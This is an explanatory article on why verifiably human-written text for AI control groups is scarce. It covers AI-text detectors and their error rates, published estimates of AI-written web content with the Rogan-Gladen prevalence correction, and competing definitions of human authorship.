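# Finding verifiably human-written text for AI research

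## What a human control group is for and why it is running short

In research on AI writing, a human control group is a set of texts that researchers take to be human-written and compare with the output or behaviour of an AI system. The system is nearly always a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which also enables it to write. The control group provides a baseline, as untreated patients do in a drug trial. For example, if a model uses the word "crucial" once in every thousand words, researchers need to know how often people use it to tell whether that rate is unusual.

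Human control groups used to be easy to get, because researchers could assume that the essays they collected were written by people. That changed in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and gave anyone with a browser access to a capable language model. Any document written since then may contain passages that a model drafted or reworded, and often only the author knows whether it does.

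### Three uses

Some studies compare AI and human writing directly, to find a bias in a model or a difference in style. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models that screen job applications favour résumés written by models. They took 2,245 résumés from a résumé-building platform, all from before generative AI spread. They had several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, write new versions of each résumé and then judge the versions. Most models favoured their own, and by the study's measure the major models had a bias of 67% to 82% against the human résumés. This result depends on people having written the original résumés. If models had written a fifth of them, a fifth of the comparisons would have been between two AI texts. Xu and colleagues found much less consistent preferences in comparisons of that kind, so the bias against people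 would probably have looked smaller than it was.

Studies of style also need a human control. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design by Reinhart and colleagues, who took the first 1,000 words of published papers and split each excerpt in two at a sentence boundary. They gave each model the first half and asked for the next 500 words in the same style, tone and diction. The real second half is a natural control because it covers the same topic at the same point in the same paper.

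Detectors need human text before anyone can use them. A detector is a program or model that estimates from the text alone whether AI wrote it. It usually returns a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as "AI". The detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Prevalence is the true share of texts in a collection that AI wrote or edited. The share that a detector flags is not the prevalence, because the detector wrongly flags some human texts and misses some AI texts.

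In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) set the thresholds for their own detectors using abstracts that the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published between 2009 and 2018. They ran each detector on abstracts it had not seen in training and chose the threshold at which it flagged 1% of them. Because the abstracts predate ChatGPT, the researchers could count every flag as a mistake. The same method can measure the false positive rate of a finished product. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged one of 5,000 such abstracts, or 0.02%.

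A small amount of AI text can spoil this procedure. Suppose that a model wrote 100 of the 5,000 calibration abstracts without the researcher's knowledge, and that those 100 got the highest scores. A threshold that flags 1% of the set, or 50 abstracts, would fall in the middle of the AI texts' scores. The researcher would report a false positive rate of 1% when the true rate was zero, and the detector would miss half of similar AI texts.

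Evaluations, the tests that measure what models can do, compare models with people. For tests of moral competence, comparison with human responses has been the gold standard, according to *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026). The responses can be short. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Four people answered each starting question with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the rules forbade language models, web search, calculators and copy-paste. People answered 90.8% of the 136 starting questions in the final benchmark correctly. That figure is somewhat inflated because the benchmark kept only starting questions that at least three of the four had solved. On all 315 candidates, the figure was 80.3%. The five best models scored 96%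 to 98% on a single try across the whole benchmark, so participants who secretly asked a model would have pulled the human score towards the models' scores.

### What has become scarce

People still write essays, reviews and letters, but text that can be shown to be human is in short supply. As Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues point out in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), the typing, deleting and rephrasing that go into a text usually go unrecorded, leaving only a plain string. Once saved, a paragraph that took someone an hour to write is the same kind of object as one pasted from a chatbot. Proof of origin has to come from outside the text, for example from a reliable date or a log of keystrokes. Such evidence is called the text's provenance, and most texts have little of it.

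Detectors have become very good, but their very low error rates come from text whose origin was already known. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gathered 9,687 English documents whose human authorship they could trust. Pangram flagged none of them, and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Gemini also flagged 0.5%, or about four, of 812 news articles that were newer than the models and that Pangram had all labelled human. These may be false alarms, or they may be the work of models too new for Pangram to detect. Desai and colleagues could not find out which, because nobody can independently verify who wrote the articles.

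A detector can label text "human" because the model that wrote it is too new for the detector to recognise. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors only on a company's earlier models and tested them on rewrites by later ones. At the sharpest break between model generations, the share of rewrites caught fell from above 99% to 3.8%. Pangram also missed most of the rewrites by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the model just after that break.

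Researchers can instead ask people to write something new, but this is getting harder too. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) recruited participants through Prolific, a paid-study site, and explicitly told them not to use outside language models. Some still pasted in text that very probably came from one. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had a different problem in a trial of programmers' productivity. Of the developers it surveyed, 30% to 50% were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. If writers are similarly reluctant, a control group will have too few of the people who rely on AI most.

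For a control group, contamination means the presence of AI-written or AI-edited text in a set labelled human. In AI research, the word also commonly means the presence of a test's questions, or paraphrases and discussions of them, in the training data of the model being tested. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) defines it this way. This second kind of contamination can also ruin a control group, regardless of who wrote the text, because a model may handle text differently if it was trained on it.

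Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, sets two conditions for an ideal control text: it could not have been in the training data, and it was produced without a model's help. Researchers are usually lucky to meet even one. An old web page predates ChatGPT but has probably been used to train some model, while a page from last week is too recent to be in the model's training data but may have been written with a model's help. Milička's article, for example, acknowledges help from the model Claude. Handwritten letters that nobody ever digitised meet both conditions.

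### The end of wordfreq

The widely used software library wordfreq gives word frequencies in more than 40 languages, but its data stop at 2021, partly for this reason. Its maintainer, Robyn Speer, drew the figures from Wikipedia, film subtitles, news, books, web pages, Twitter and Reddit. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer doubts that "anyone has reliable information" about how people have used language since 2021. The open web, one of the library's sources, had filled up with model output. Speer's example is "delve", which ChatGPT used so heavily that the word's overall frequency rose about tenfold.

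*wordfreq* had a defence against odd sources, which Speer compares to the scoring of figure skating. For each word, it drops the highest and lowest frequencies and averages the rest. This works well when one source goes wrong. English had seven sources, but the books, news and subtitles came largely from fixed collections of 2012 to 2018, so an update would mainly have refreshed Wikipedia, the web, Twitter and Reddit. If AI text had inflated the frequency of "delve" in all four, the rule would have dropped one of them and left three inflated figures among the five it averaged.

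Speer had other reasons besides AI text. Twitter, by then X, no longer made its raw data available, and Reddit had begun to sell its archives at a very high price. Speer also did not want to do work that people might confuse with generative AI or that might benefit it. And "anyone" is perhaps too strong, because researchers have since estimated how much of certain kinds of text AI has written or altered. Such an estimate could correct the count for a few conspicuous words, but correcting every word, in every source and in 40 languages, would be much harder.

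### The comparison with low-background steel

People who prize text from before ChatGPT often liken it to low-background steel. Steelmaking takes in a great deal of air, or oxygen from the air, and after the first nuclear explosions in 1945 the air carried radioactive particles that ended up in the metal. The amounts were tiny. But an instrument that measures faint radiation cannot have radioactive walls, so for some specialist jobs, as Chemistry World's *Low-background steel* explains, builders looked for steel from before the bomb, much of it in sunken warships. Milička expects texts demonstrably from before 2020 to gain value in the same way. Swan, in *Epochs of contamination*, makes the comparison for the Internet Archive and its trillion saved web pages, and John Graham-Cumming has given the steel's name to a catalogue of pre-AI sources. (Swan also worries about models that learn from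 the output of earlier models, but that is a separate problem, which concerns the quality of future models rather than the choice of a control group.)

The comparison with low-background steel holds in one important respect, because in both cases a date can replace a test. A newspaper from 1995 doesn't need to be run through an AI detector, just as the hull of a ship that sank in 1919 doesn't need to be tested for fallout.

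Steel of unknown date, though, is easy to test, because a counter placed next to it can measure its radioactivity. EURAMET's *Confidence in recycled steel* notes that European Union rules require scrap recyclers to certify the radioactive content of each consignment. A buyer can therefore establish that a new batch is clean. A detector of AI text can rely only on habits of wording, which change from one generation of models to the next, whereas the radioactive cobalt in contaminated steel always gives off the same radiation.

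Unlike old steel, old text is also often a poor substitute for new material. A collection from 2019 lacks the topics and turns of phrase that have come up since. Milička observes that it also can't show whether AI has changed the way people write, because that question requires new human text. Supervised writing sessions could supply some, but Milička objects that writing in a controlled setting is no longer the naturally occurring language that this branch of linguistics studies.

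Unlike a wreck, which scrap dealers can cut up for steel only once, a text archive can serve any number of researchers. But any copy on the open web may end up in training data, which would make the text unusable for studies that need material new to the model.

The largest difference is that the radioactive contamination has declined, while AI text is still increasing. Radiation from atmospheric weapons tests peaked at about 0.11 millisieverts a year worldwide and began to fall in 1963, when the Partial Test Ban Treaty came into force. By 2008 it was down to about a twentieth of the peak. New steel is now clean enough for most sensitive work, so the old wrecks matter much less than they did. By contrast, Nakajima and Mizuno cite an estimate that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 contain AI text. That text also doesn't decay as cobalt-60 does, which loses half its activity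 in a little over five years. An abstract that a model rewrote in 2024 will be just as much a contaminant in 2050.

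## Estimating how much recent text is written with AI

A random sample of recent web text will contain a good deal of AI writing. Published estimates of the share range from a tenth to a half. The estimates differ mostly because the studies counted different things, and partly because the detectors make errors.

### Four estimates

Three of the four estimates below use Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies a large part of the public web about once a month. Each copy, or crawl, contains both pages from the previous week and pages unchanged for fifteen years.

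In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. They scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI) with Open Pangram, a free detector from the company behind Pangram, and counted pages that scored at least 0.2. In the July 2026 crawl, 10% of pages reached that threshold. Among pages from after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. However, the researchers could date only some pages, because just 10% to 15% have a publication date in their code.

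Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 web crawls. They used software to remove menus and footers, then dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words). After adjusting for the AI detectors' mistakes, they estimated that 23.6% of the remaining pages in the last crawl, from August 2026, contained text that AI had written or edited. For pages entirely in English, the estimate was 32.8%.

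Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked only at new pages. They aimed to sample 10,000 addresses a month between August 2022 and May 2025 from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, with no more than one address per site. They took the archive's first copy of each page and ran its longest paragraph through Pangram if that paragraph was in English and had at least 100 words. By the first half of 2025, Pangram classed up to 35% of a month's pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

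The highest figure comes from Graphite, a marketing firm that helps companies attract visitors from search engines and chatbots. Its May 2026 report, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, covers 55,400 English articles and list-style articles in Common Crawl. Graphite ran three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks) on each article and averaged the results. On that measure, 49.9% of the articles from the first quarter of 2026 were mainly AI-generated. Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject, and it published its classifications without the web addresses, so outsiders can redo the averages but can't read the articles.

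| Study | Text counted | What counts as AI | Corrected for detector errors? | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 crawl | Score of 0.2 or more | No | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in that crawl with a date after ChatGPT's release | Score of 0.2 or more | No | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 crawl | Any AI writing or editing | Yes | 23.6% (English only: 32.8%) |
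| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the archive, first half of 2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | No | Up to 35% |
| Graphite | English articles from January to March 2026 | Most of the article | No | 49.9% |

### What the studies counted

Estimates of how much text is written with AI depend most on the age of the text. Many pages in a 2026 crawl are older than ChatGPT and lower the average, so the share that Bestvater and colleagues found rises from 10% to 35% when they keep only pages with a recent date. For a researcher who wants recent writing, the relevant figures are those for new text, which start at about a third.

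Search Engine Journal attributes most of the gap between 10% and 50% to the kinds of pages counted, because the lower figure covers forums, homepages and category pages, where people have little use for AI, and the higher one covers only articles. Graphite also counted only pages with code that labels them as articles for search engines. Site owners who add such labels tend to care about search traffic, so they are probably more likely than most to publish AI articles in bulk.

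Dolezal and colleagues took one page per site, so a small business's site counted as much as a national newspaper's. AI text is more common on small, little-known sites, so this method probably gives a higher figure than a count of all new pages would. But a page that is new to the archive may be years old, which lowers the figure.

Graphite's rule that AI must account for most of the article probably makes little difference, even though it looks stricter than the others. Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of the articles, and GPTZero labelled 6.4% as mixed. They labelled nearly all the rest as either human or AI.

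Graphite's estimate of the AI-generated share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) presented this as a sign that the growth of AI writing had levelled off. Visokay and colleagues found that growth in the AI share of all pages has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year in the two years before January 2025 to 8.1 since then. These findings can both be true, because if half of all new articles are AI-generated, the share in the whole archive will keep rising towards a half as they accumulate. A constant share of new articles wouldn't make that rise speed up, though, so the AI share of other kinds of pages, such as shop listings and company pages, may have been catching up with that of articles. For English-only pages the recent rate is 10.8 points a year, so any estimate will be a full point out of date in about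 five weeks.

All four studies relied on some version of Pangram, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Visokay and colleagues compared the commercial Pangram 4 with the free model on texts known to be AI-written. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that the free model missed, but only 4% of those the free model caught. If some kind of AI writing escapes every version of Pangram, all four estimates are too low, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

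### From flagged share to prevalence

A researcher who knows a detector's error rates can calculate the prevalence from the share of pages that it flags.

Take a collection in which the prevalence, the true AI share, is *p*. The detector flags a fraction of the AI pages equal to its sensitivity, *s*. It also flags a fraction of the human pages, which make up 1 − *p* of the collection, equal to its false positive rate, *f*. Adding the two groups gives

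flagged share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

The right-hand side equals *f* + *p* × (*s* − *f*). Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by (*s* − *f*) leaves the prevalence:

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists use this formula, which they call the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it the same way.

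Suppose that a detector flags 20% of a collection of English pages. On a standard set of AI texts, Visokay and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 72% for Open Pangram. On English-only web pages from before 2022, they measured a false positive rate of 4.5%. With those rates, the prevalence is

(0.20 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045) = 0.155 / 0.675 = 0.23

So about 230 in every 1,000 pages contain AI text. As a check, the detector would flag about 165 of those 230 pages (72%) and about 35 of the 770 human pages (4.5%), for a total of about 200.

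The estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate. Visokay and colleagues set the detector's threshold to give a rate of 1% on standard human texts, but the rate found on real web pages was 4.5%. Using 1% instead of 4.5% would raise the estimate by four points, to 0.19 / 0.71, or 27%.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody knows which web pages AI wrote, so nobody can check what share of them a detector catches. Researchers have to use test collections instead, and Open Pangram's sensitivity on English text ranged from 66% to 100% between collections. If 20% of pages are flagged and the false positive rate is 4.5%, the estimated prevalence is 25% at 66% sensitivity and 16% at 100%. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) applied the correction to scientific papers and assumed that its detectors caught all or nearly all AI-written text. That assumption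 gives the lowest estimate for a given flagged share.

The correction hardly matters for very accurate detectors. Graphite measured average false positive and miss rates between 1% and 2%, and applying the formula with these rates changes 49.9% to 49.6%. But the firm measured the miss rate on articles that three models had written from summaries, with no human editing. Published AI-generated articles that someone has edited may be harder to detect.

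The formula also fails if a detector flags AI and human text equally often, because the denominator is zero and the flagged share contains no information about prevalence. If the false positive rate is higher than the flagged share, the estimate is negative. This could easily happen with pages that mix English and another language, because Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of such pages from before 2022. Applying that rate to a collection with 20% flagged would give a prevalence of about minus 20%. Unless the sample is tiny, a result like that means one of the error rates was measured on the wrong kind of text.

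A margin of error for the corrected figure should allow for uncertainty in both error rates. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* describes four of the usual methods for this formula. Three treat sensitivity and the false positive rate as known exactly, and the fourth, Rogan and Gladen's own, allows for the uncertainty but is known to perform poorly. The simplest remedy is to repeat the calculation with several plausible values, as above, and report the whole range.

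Visokay and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates the prevalence of AI text and the detectors' error rates together, using Open Pangram on every page and a second detector of a different type on pages containing English. The model makes a separate estimate for each combination of language, length, domain ending and number of incoming links, then weights each one by the number of such pages. It also allows the detectors' error rates to shift once, after 2021, because newer language models write differently from the ones in the test collections.

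The model gives a 95% probability that the true value for August 2026 lies between 22.9% and 24.4% (a 95% credible interval). This range understates the real uncertainty because it takes the model's assumptions as given. Without the shift in error rates, the estimate rises to 27.7%, although that version fits the data much worse. In a small pilot, the researchers let the false positive rate keep changing from crawl to crawl. The estimate for the latest crawls then fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much change they allowed, because growing detector error could explain part of the recent rise in flags. The two versions could not be distinguished using the data. The estimate of about 24%, rather than a much lower figure, therefore depends on the plausible but hard-to-test assumption that detectors have not become steadily more prone to flag human writing.

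Even a perfect correction gives only the share of pages that contain AI text. A researcher can learn from it that about 230 of 1,000 pages do, but not which ones to remove.

### Why two studies of the same archive disagree

Bestvater and colleagues estimated the AI share of English pages at 10%, while Visokay and colleagues estimated it at 32.8%. The estimates differ even though the two teams sampled the same archive a month apart and used the same free detector.

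More than half of this gap probably comes from the pages that Visokay and colleagues left out. Only 58% of the pages in Common Crawl had enough main text to qualify. If the same percentage of English pages qualified, and none of the excluded pages contained AI text, then 32.8% of the qualifying pages would equal 19% of all English pages.

Unlike Visokay and colleagues, Bestvater and colleagues gave the detector the whole text of each page, including menus and footers, which probably lowers the score of an AI-written article on the page. Their threshold also seems to have been stricter. They chose it to match the results of Pangram's commercial version, and it flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay and colleagues' threshold flagged 4.5% of older English-language pages.

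Finally, Bestvater and colleagues reported the flagged share without correcting for detection errors. Correcting for a false positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 72% raises their estimate from 10% to 13%, which explains only a small part of the difference.

Visokay and colleagues tried to reconcile the two results. They calculated that their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English pages if they left nothing out and did not extract the main text. They write that this range "brackets" the 10%, but the whole range is three to nine points above it. One possible explanation for the gap is that the detector misses more AI text on whole pages than in tests. If 19% of all English pages do contain AI text, Bestvater and colleagues' set-up must have caught just under half of it. This is hard to check because the Pew Research Center gives no sensitivity for the set-up.

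The higher figure is more useful for assembling a control group, because a researcher who wants prose will also discard login screens and lists of links, leaving the kind of page that Visokay and colleagues counted. The English figure was also their steadiest result, staying between 32.2% and 33.6% in all 15 versions of the model that allowed the error rates to shift once and prevalence to change over time. A random sample of 1,000 such pages from August 2026 would include about 330 that AI had written or edited. The number would probably be higher in a sample of only new articles.

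### Where recent text is least affected

AI text is much rarer on some parts of the web. Both studies of Common Crawl found the least on addresses ending in .gov, which belong to US government bodies, and .edu, which belong mostly to American universities.

| Web ending | Bestvater and colleagues, English pages, 2026 crawls | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
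| .net | not reported | 20.4% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The two columns show the same ranking but different rates. The .gov rate in the left column comes from only 669 pages. The detector flagged about five of them, and at a rate that low, many of the flags could be false alarms.

AI text is also less common on sites that many others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by the number and importance of their incoming links. In the top group, which includes Wikimedia, Mozilla, Harvard and the Financial Times, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the bottom group, where a typical site might belong to a dog-walking service or a hair salon, the share was 27.5%. The difference hardly changed when every group was given the same mix of languages, page lengths and web address endings. AI text was also less common on shorter pages, at about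 15% for those under 150 words and 30% for those of 300 words or more.

Pages without English seem to contain less AI text, at 17.0%, but that estimate is unreliable. Open Pangram caught only 36% of the non-English AI texts in the test collection, which came from 2023 models. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample were in languages with no test texts. Depending on the assumptions, the estimate ranges from 13.3% to 18.4%, or up to 22.3% if the error rates are held fixed. A researcher working in French or Japanese can't tell from this estimate how much AI text to expect.

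Taking the whole control group from government and university sites would reduce the contamination but not remove it, since a sample of 1,000 .gov pages would still include about 58 (5.8%) with AI text. In the earlier example of the calibration abstracts, 2% contamination was enough to spoil the detector's threshold.

The bigger problem is that these sites publish particular kinds of writing. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot's product descriptions use more superlatives than people's do. A comparison with tax guidance and course catalogues would show a large difference even if the chatbot wrote exactly like a human copywriter. A sample from the most linked domains has a similar bias, because many of them belong to large organisations with professional editors. These domains make up 0.001% of all domains and hold 2.7% of the pages. The two least linked groups, which contain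 the small businesses, local clubs and personal sites, hold 70.5% of the pages.

Weighting can't fully correct such a sample. Visokay and colleagues tried to estimate what the .gov share would be if government pages had the same mix of languages, lengths and link rankings as the whole web. The combinations that occur on .gov sites account for only 22.5% of the web's pages, and those on .edu sites for 16.6%. The model had to extrapolate for the rest. A researcher who wants to know how people write on the rest of the web would also have to extrapolate, with no human text of those kinds to check the result against.

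## Deciding what counts as human-written

Researchers need to define "human-written" before they look for text, because the definition determines which texts qualify and what evidence could show that they do. Estimates of AI text on the web have used different definitions. Graphite counted articles that were mostly AI-generated, while Visokay and colleagues counted any page with AI writing or editing. If a journalist drafts a column and a chatbot tidies two paragraphs, the column counts as AI text only under the second definition.

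Different definitions also require different evidence. A date before November 2022 rules out ChatGPT, but no date can show that someone writing in 2026 used a model only to correct spelling. Showing that requires a log of the writing process or an author whose word the researcher trusts. A researcher who collects essays before settling on a definition may find that nobody recorded the evidence it requires.

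Borderline cases are also common. Pangram, the company behind the detector, cites an OpenAI study in which two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT were to modify text the user had supplied.

### Ideas and wording

A writer can get ideas, wording or both from a machine. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) defines a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, including its claims, its events and their order, and counts everything else as wording. Most kinds of help, old and new, can be described by how much of each they supply.

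| How the text came about | Who decided what to say | Who chose the words |
|---|---|---|
| Typed without aids | Person | Person |
| Typed with a spell checker | Person | Person |
| Typed with autocomplete | Person | Mostly the person |
| A language model corrects the spelling | Person | Person, if the model changes nothing else |
| A language model rewords the draft | Person | Person and model |
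| Software translates the person's text | Person | Machine |
| A language model writes from the person's outline | Person | Model |
| The person writes from a model's outline | Model | Person |
| A language model writes from a one-line request | Model | Model |

Text corrected with an ordinary spell checker can still count as human-written. Spell checkers restore the word the writer intended, and they were so common before ChatGPT that excluding text that used them would disqualify most typed text of the last few decades. Autocomplete is more of a concern because it suggests words the writer may not have had in mind. A sensible limit is to accept single-word suggestions and to treat a tool that finishes whole sentences as a language model.

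Machine-translated text belongs much closer to the machine-written end, because software chose nearly every word, even though the ideas are a person's. Desai and colleagues left machine-translated web spam out of the documents whose human authorship they trusted. They also left out everything not in English, because they suspected that translation software had been involved. Machine translation is older than ChatGPT, so an early date doesn't rule it out.

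### Origin or resemblance

Dycke and colleagues sort current definitions of human-written text into two types. Some depend on the text's origin, which they call its genesis, meaning who produced each part of it. Others are population-based and depend on whether the text resembles a reference collection of human writing.

For the first family, each token (a word or piece of a word) gets one of three labels: human, AI or mixed. "Mixed" covers cases such as a person's words that a model has corrected. The AI share of a passage is then

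AI share = number of AI tokens / total number of tokens

and a threshold, *τ*, turns the share into a verdict:

label = AI if AI share ≥ *τ*, otherwise human

The passage can be the whole document or a single sentence. Two further versions allow some AI sentences. In one, this depends on the request behind each sentence, so "fix my grammar" might be allowed but not "write me an argument". In the other, it depends on the content, so a linking sentence might be allowed but not one that carries a main point.

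By contrast, under the population-based definition that Dycke and colleagues tested, a stretch of text is human if every pair of neighbouring words in it also occurs in the reference collection. The argument for this approach is that models can produce human text, for example by repeating a stock phrase or a passage from their training data. A lawyer checking a contract against existing contracts may not care whether a person or a model wrote a standard clause.

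Resemblance is a poor definition for a control group, though, because it requires a collection of certified human text, which is what the researcher is trying to assemble. The result also depends on whose writing is in the collection. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, argues that no single distribution of human prose exists, since a mathematician's proof of a lemma, a schoolchild's exam answer and a novelist's fifteenth revision are not samples from one source. If a scientist writes carefully in a second language without using AI, the text could still be classed as AI-written because it does not resemble the collection.

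Dycke and colleagues also considered a reference collection for each author, which would avoid part of that problem. They could not test it because most of their participants had contributed only one text written without AI.

### One essay under several rules

Suppose a student hands in an essay of 20 sentences, each 20 words long, and a model wrote three of them. The model wrote 60 of the 400 words, so the AI share is 60 / 400 = 0.15, counting each word as one token.

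| Rule | Label |
|---|---|
| No AI words allowed | AI |
| Whole essay, threshold 0.1 | AI |
| Whole essay, threshold 0.15 | AI |
| Whole essay, threshold 0.2 | Human |
| Whole essay, threshold 0.5 | Human |
| Sentence by sentence, threshold 0.5 | 17 sentences human, 3 AI |

Dycke and colleagues consider thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 typical, so the essay could be labeled human or AI depending on which typical threshold is used. With a threshold of 0, the formula would label every text AI, because every text has an AI share of at least 0. Two benchmarks come close to this by labeling as AI every document that a model was asked to rewrite. Some of these documents contain no AI tokens, presumably because the model returned the text unchanged.

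The position of the words also matters. If the 60 AI words were spread evenly, three to a sentence, the whole essay would get the same label as before at any given threshold. But each sentence would have an AI share of 0.15, so a sentence-level rule would label 20 sentences as AI at a threshold of 0.1 and none at 0.5.

The choice of threshold also affects how well a detector appears to perform. Dycke and colleagues ran one simple detector on six datasets, varying only the threshold that determined which texts counted as AI-written. They scored it by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of AI texts the detector caught with the share of its flags that were correct. Between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, the score changed by at least 0.07 on every dataset and by as much as 0.8 on one.

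### Light edits

Now suppose the student wrote all 20 sentences and asked a model to polish three of them. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark* (Bsharat, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OpAI-Bench, a test set built from cases like this. Models edited each of 15,722 human documents, including student essays that average about 400 words, in eight steps. In the first step, a model polished 15% of the sentences. From then on, the benchmark labels the document as AI, and it labels every word of a polished sentence as AI, even if the model didn't change that word.

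Desai and colleagues report that the median change at this first step is 2% of the words, or eight words in a 400-word essay. So the AI share of the invented essay could be 15% if all 60 words in the polished sentences count as AI-written, 2% if only the changed words do, or 0% if all 60 count as mixed, because Dycke and colleagues' formula leaves mixed words out of the AI total.

Pangram has a more lenient rule and labels a text "AI-assisted" only when AI editing exceeds a certain amount. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on human texts that a model had edited, because doing so would have penalized it for using a different definition. Their own rule for those texts was as strict as the benchmark's and counted any human text that had passed through a language model as AI prose.

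Pangram has used more than one rule for labelling text human. For version 3.3 of the detector, Pangram (2026) lists four bands on a scale from 0 to 1: human up to 0.25, lightly assisted up to 0.5, moderately assisted up to 0.75, and AI above that. When the company introduced the intermediate labels, it switched them off by default for free users, whose results labelled lightly assisted text human and moderately assisted text AI-generated. A researcher who reports only that "Pangram labelled the text human" leaves unclear whether that label included lightly assisted text.

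Allowing light editing by a model doesn't make texts easy to sort, either. In a benchmark of student essays, Rajendhran and colleagues found that Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of human essays after a model had made only minor corrections, and 94.3% after a full rewrite that kept the content. Researchers who allow minor corrections in a control group therefore can't rely on this detector to enforce that limit.

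Two texts with the same percentage of AI editing may have been edited very differently. *MixDetect* (2026) calculates the overall amount of editing by multiplying its scope (how much of the text it touches) by its intensity (how strongly it changes the parts it touches). A 400-word essay scores 0.15 if a model completely rewrites 15% of it, or if a model makes changes of intensity 0.15 throughout. In the first case, a researcher could still extract and use the 340 untouched words, but in the second there may be no clean paragraph left.

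*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) measures how much of a book is flagged as AI text, not how heavily AI was used in the flagged parts. It divides each book into windows and calculates the share that Pangram labels anything other than human. A book has "light" AI text if that share is above zero and at most 25%. A 300-page novel with 60 flagged pages therefore has "light" AI text, whether a model wrote those pages or corrected their grammar.

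Middle categories can also combine mixed authorship with uncertain classification. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) groups Pangram's "mixed" label, for articles with both human and AI text, with "possibly AI" and "likely AI", which indicate uncertainty. In a comparison with GPTZero, the researchers counted GPTZero's "mixed" articles as AI to get two classes. Both choices are defensible for a survey of newspapers, but they would affect any control group built from the remaining "human" articles.

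### Stories written from a model's plan

All the rules so far concern wording, so they would count a text as fully human if a person got the plot from a chatbot but wrote every sentence alone. Rajendhran and colleagues tested this case with a collection called TwiceTold. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol generate 50 stories of about 500 words each and reduced each story to an outline. Then 17 computer science graduate students and faculty members wrote new stories from the outlines without seeing the originals. They wrote in person, which made secret use of AI less likely.

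Pangram 4 flagged four of these 50 stories (8%). The researchers attributed even those flags to character names typical of AI fiction, such as Mara, which presumably came from the outlines. Their own detector, IdeaLens, flagged 68%. It classifies a document using only an outline, in which a language model has described each point in a few words.

IdeaLens may have been right to classify some of the 16 stories it missed as human, because a writer who invents much of a story's world has supplied some of its ideas. These stories mostly followed their outlines but added new events or details of the setting, and 12 of them had elements of fantasy or speculative fiction.

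The researchers also tested the reverse case, in which models wrote documents from human plans of increasing detail. IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the documents when the prompt named only the topic and 6.8% when it contained a full human outline. Pangram 4 still flagged 92.4% of the documents written from full outlines, correctly, since a model had written every word. Rajendhran and colleagues say that neither label is right for the levels in between, where the ideas were partly the person's.

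This question has already come up outside research. In August 2026, Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated, and Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI". The *Journal*'s opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended the piece, saying the argument was Druckenmiller's own, but offered no chat logs or drafts to show it. IdeaLens flagged the ideas as AI-generated too, though its developers note that this is only a prediction.

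Idea detection isn't yet good enough to certify a control group. IdeaLens was trained on a million web documents with labels from Pangram, on the assumption that each document's ideas and words had the same source. It caught only 51% to 79% of stories by four newer models. General-purpose models may do better. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as a model's in 98% of cases where a person had written from an AI plan. But those cases were the TwiceTold stories, 50 short stories by computer scientists, which are weak evidence of how well it would do on essays or reviews.

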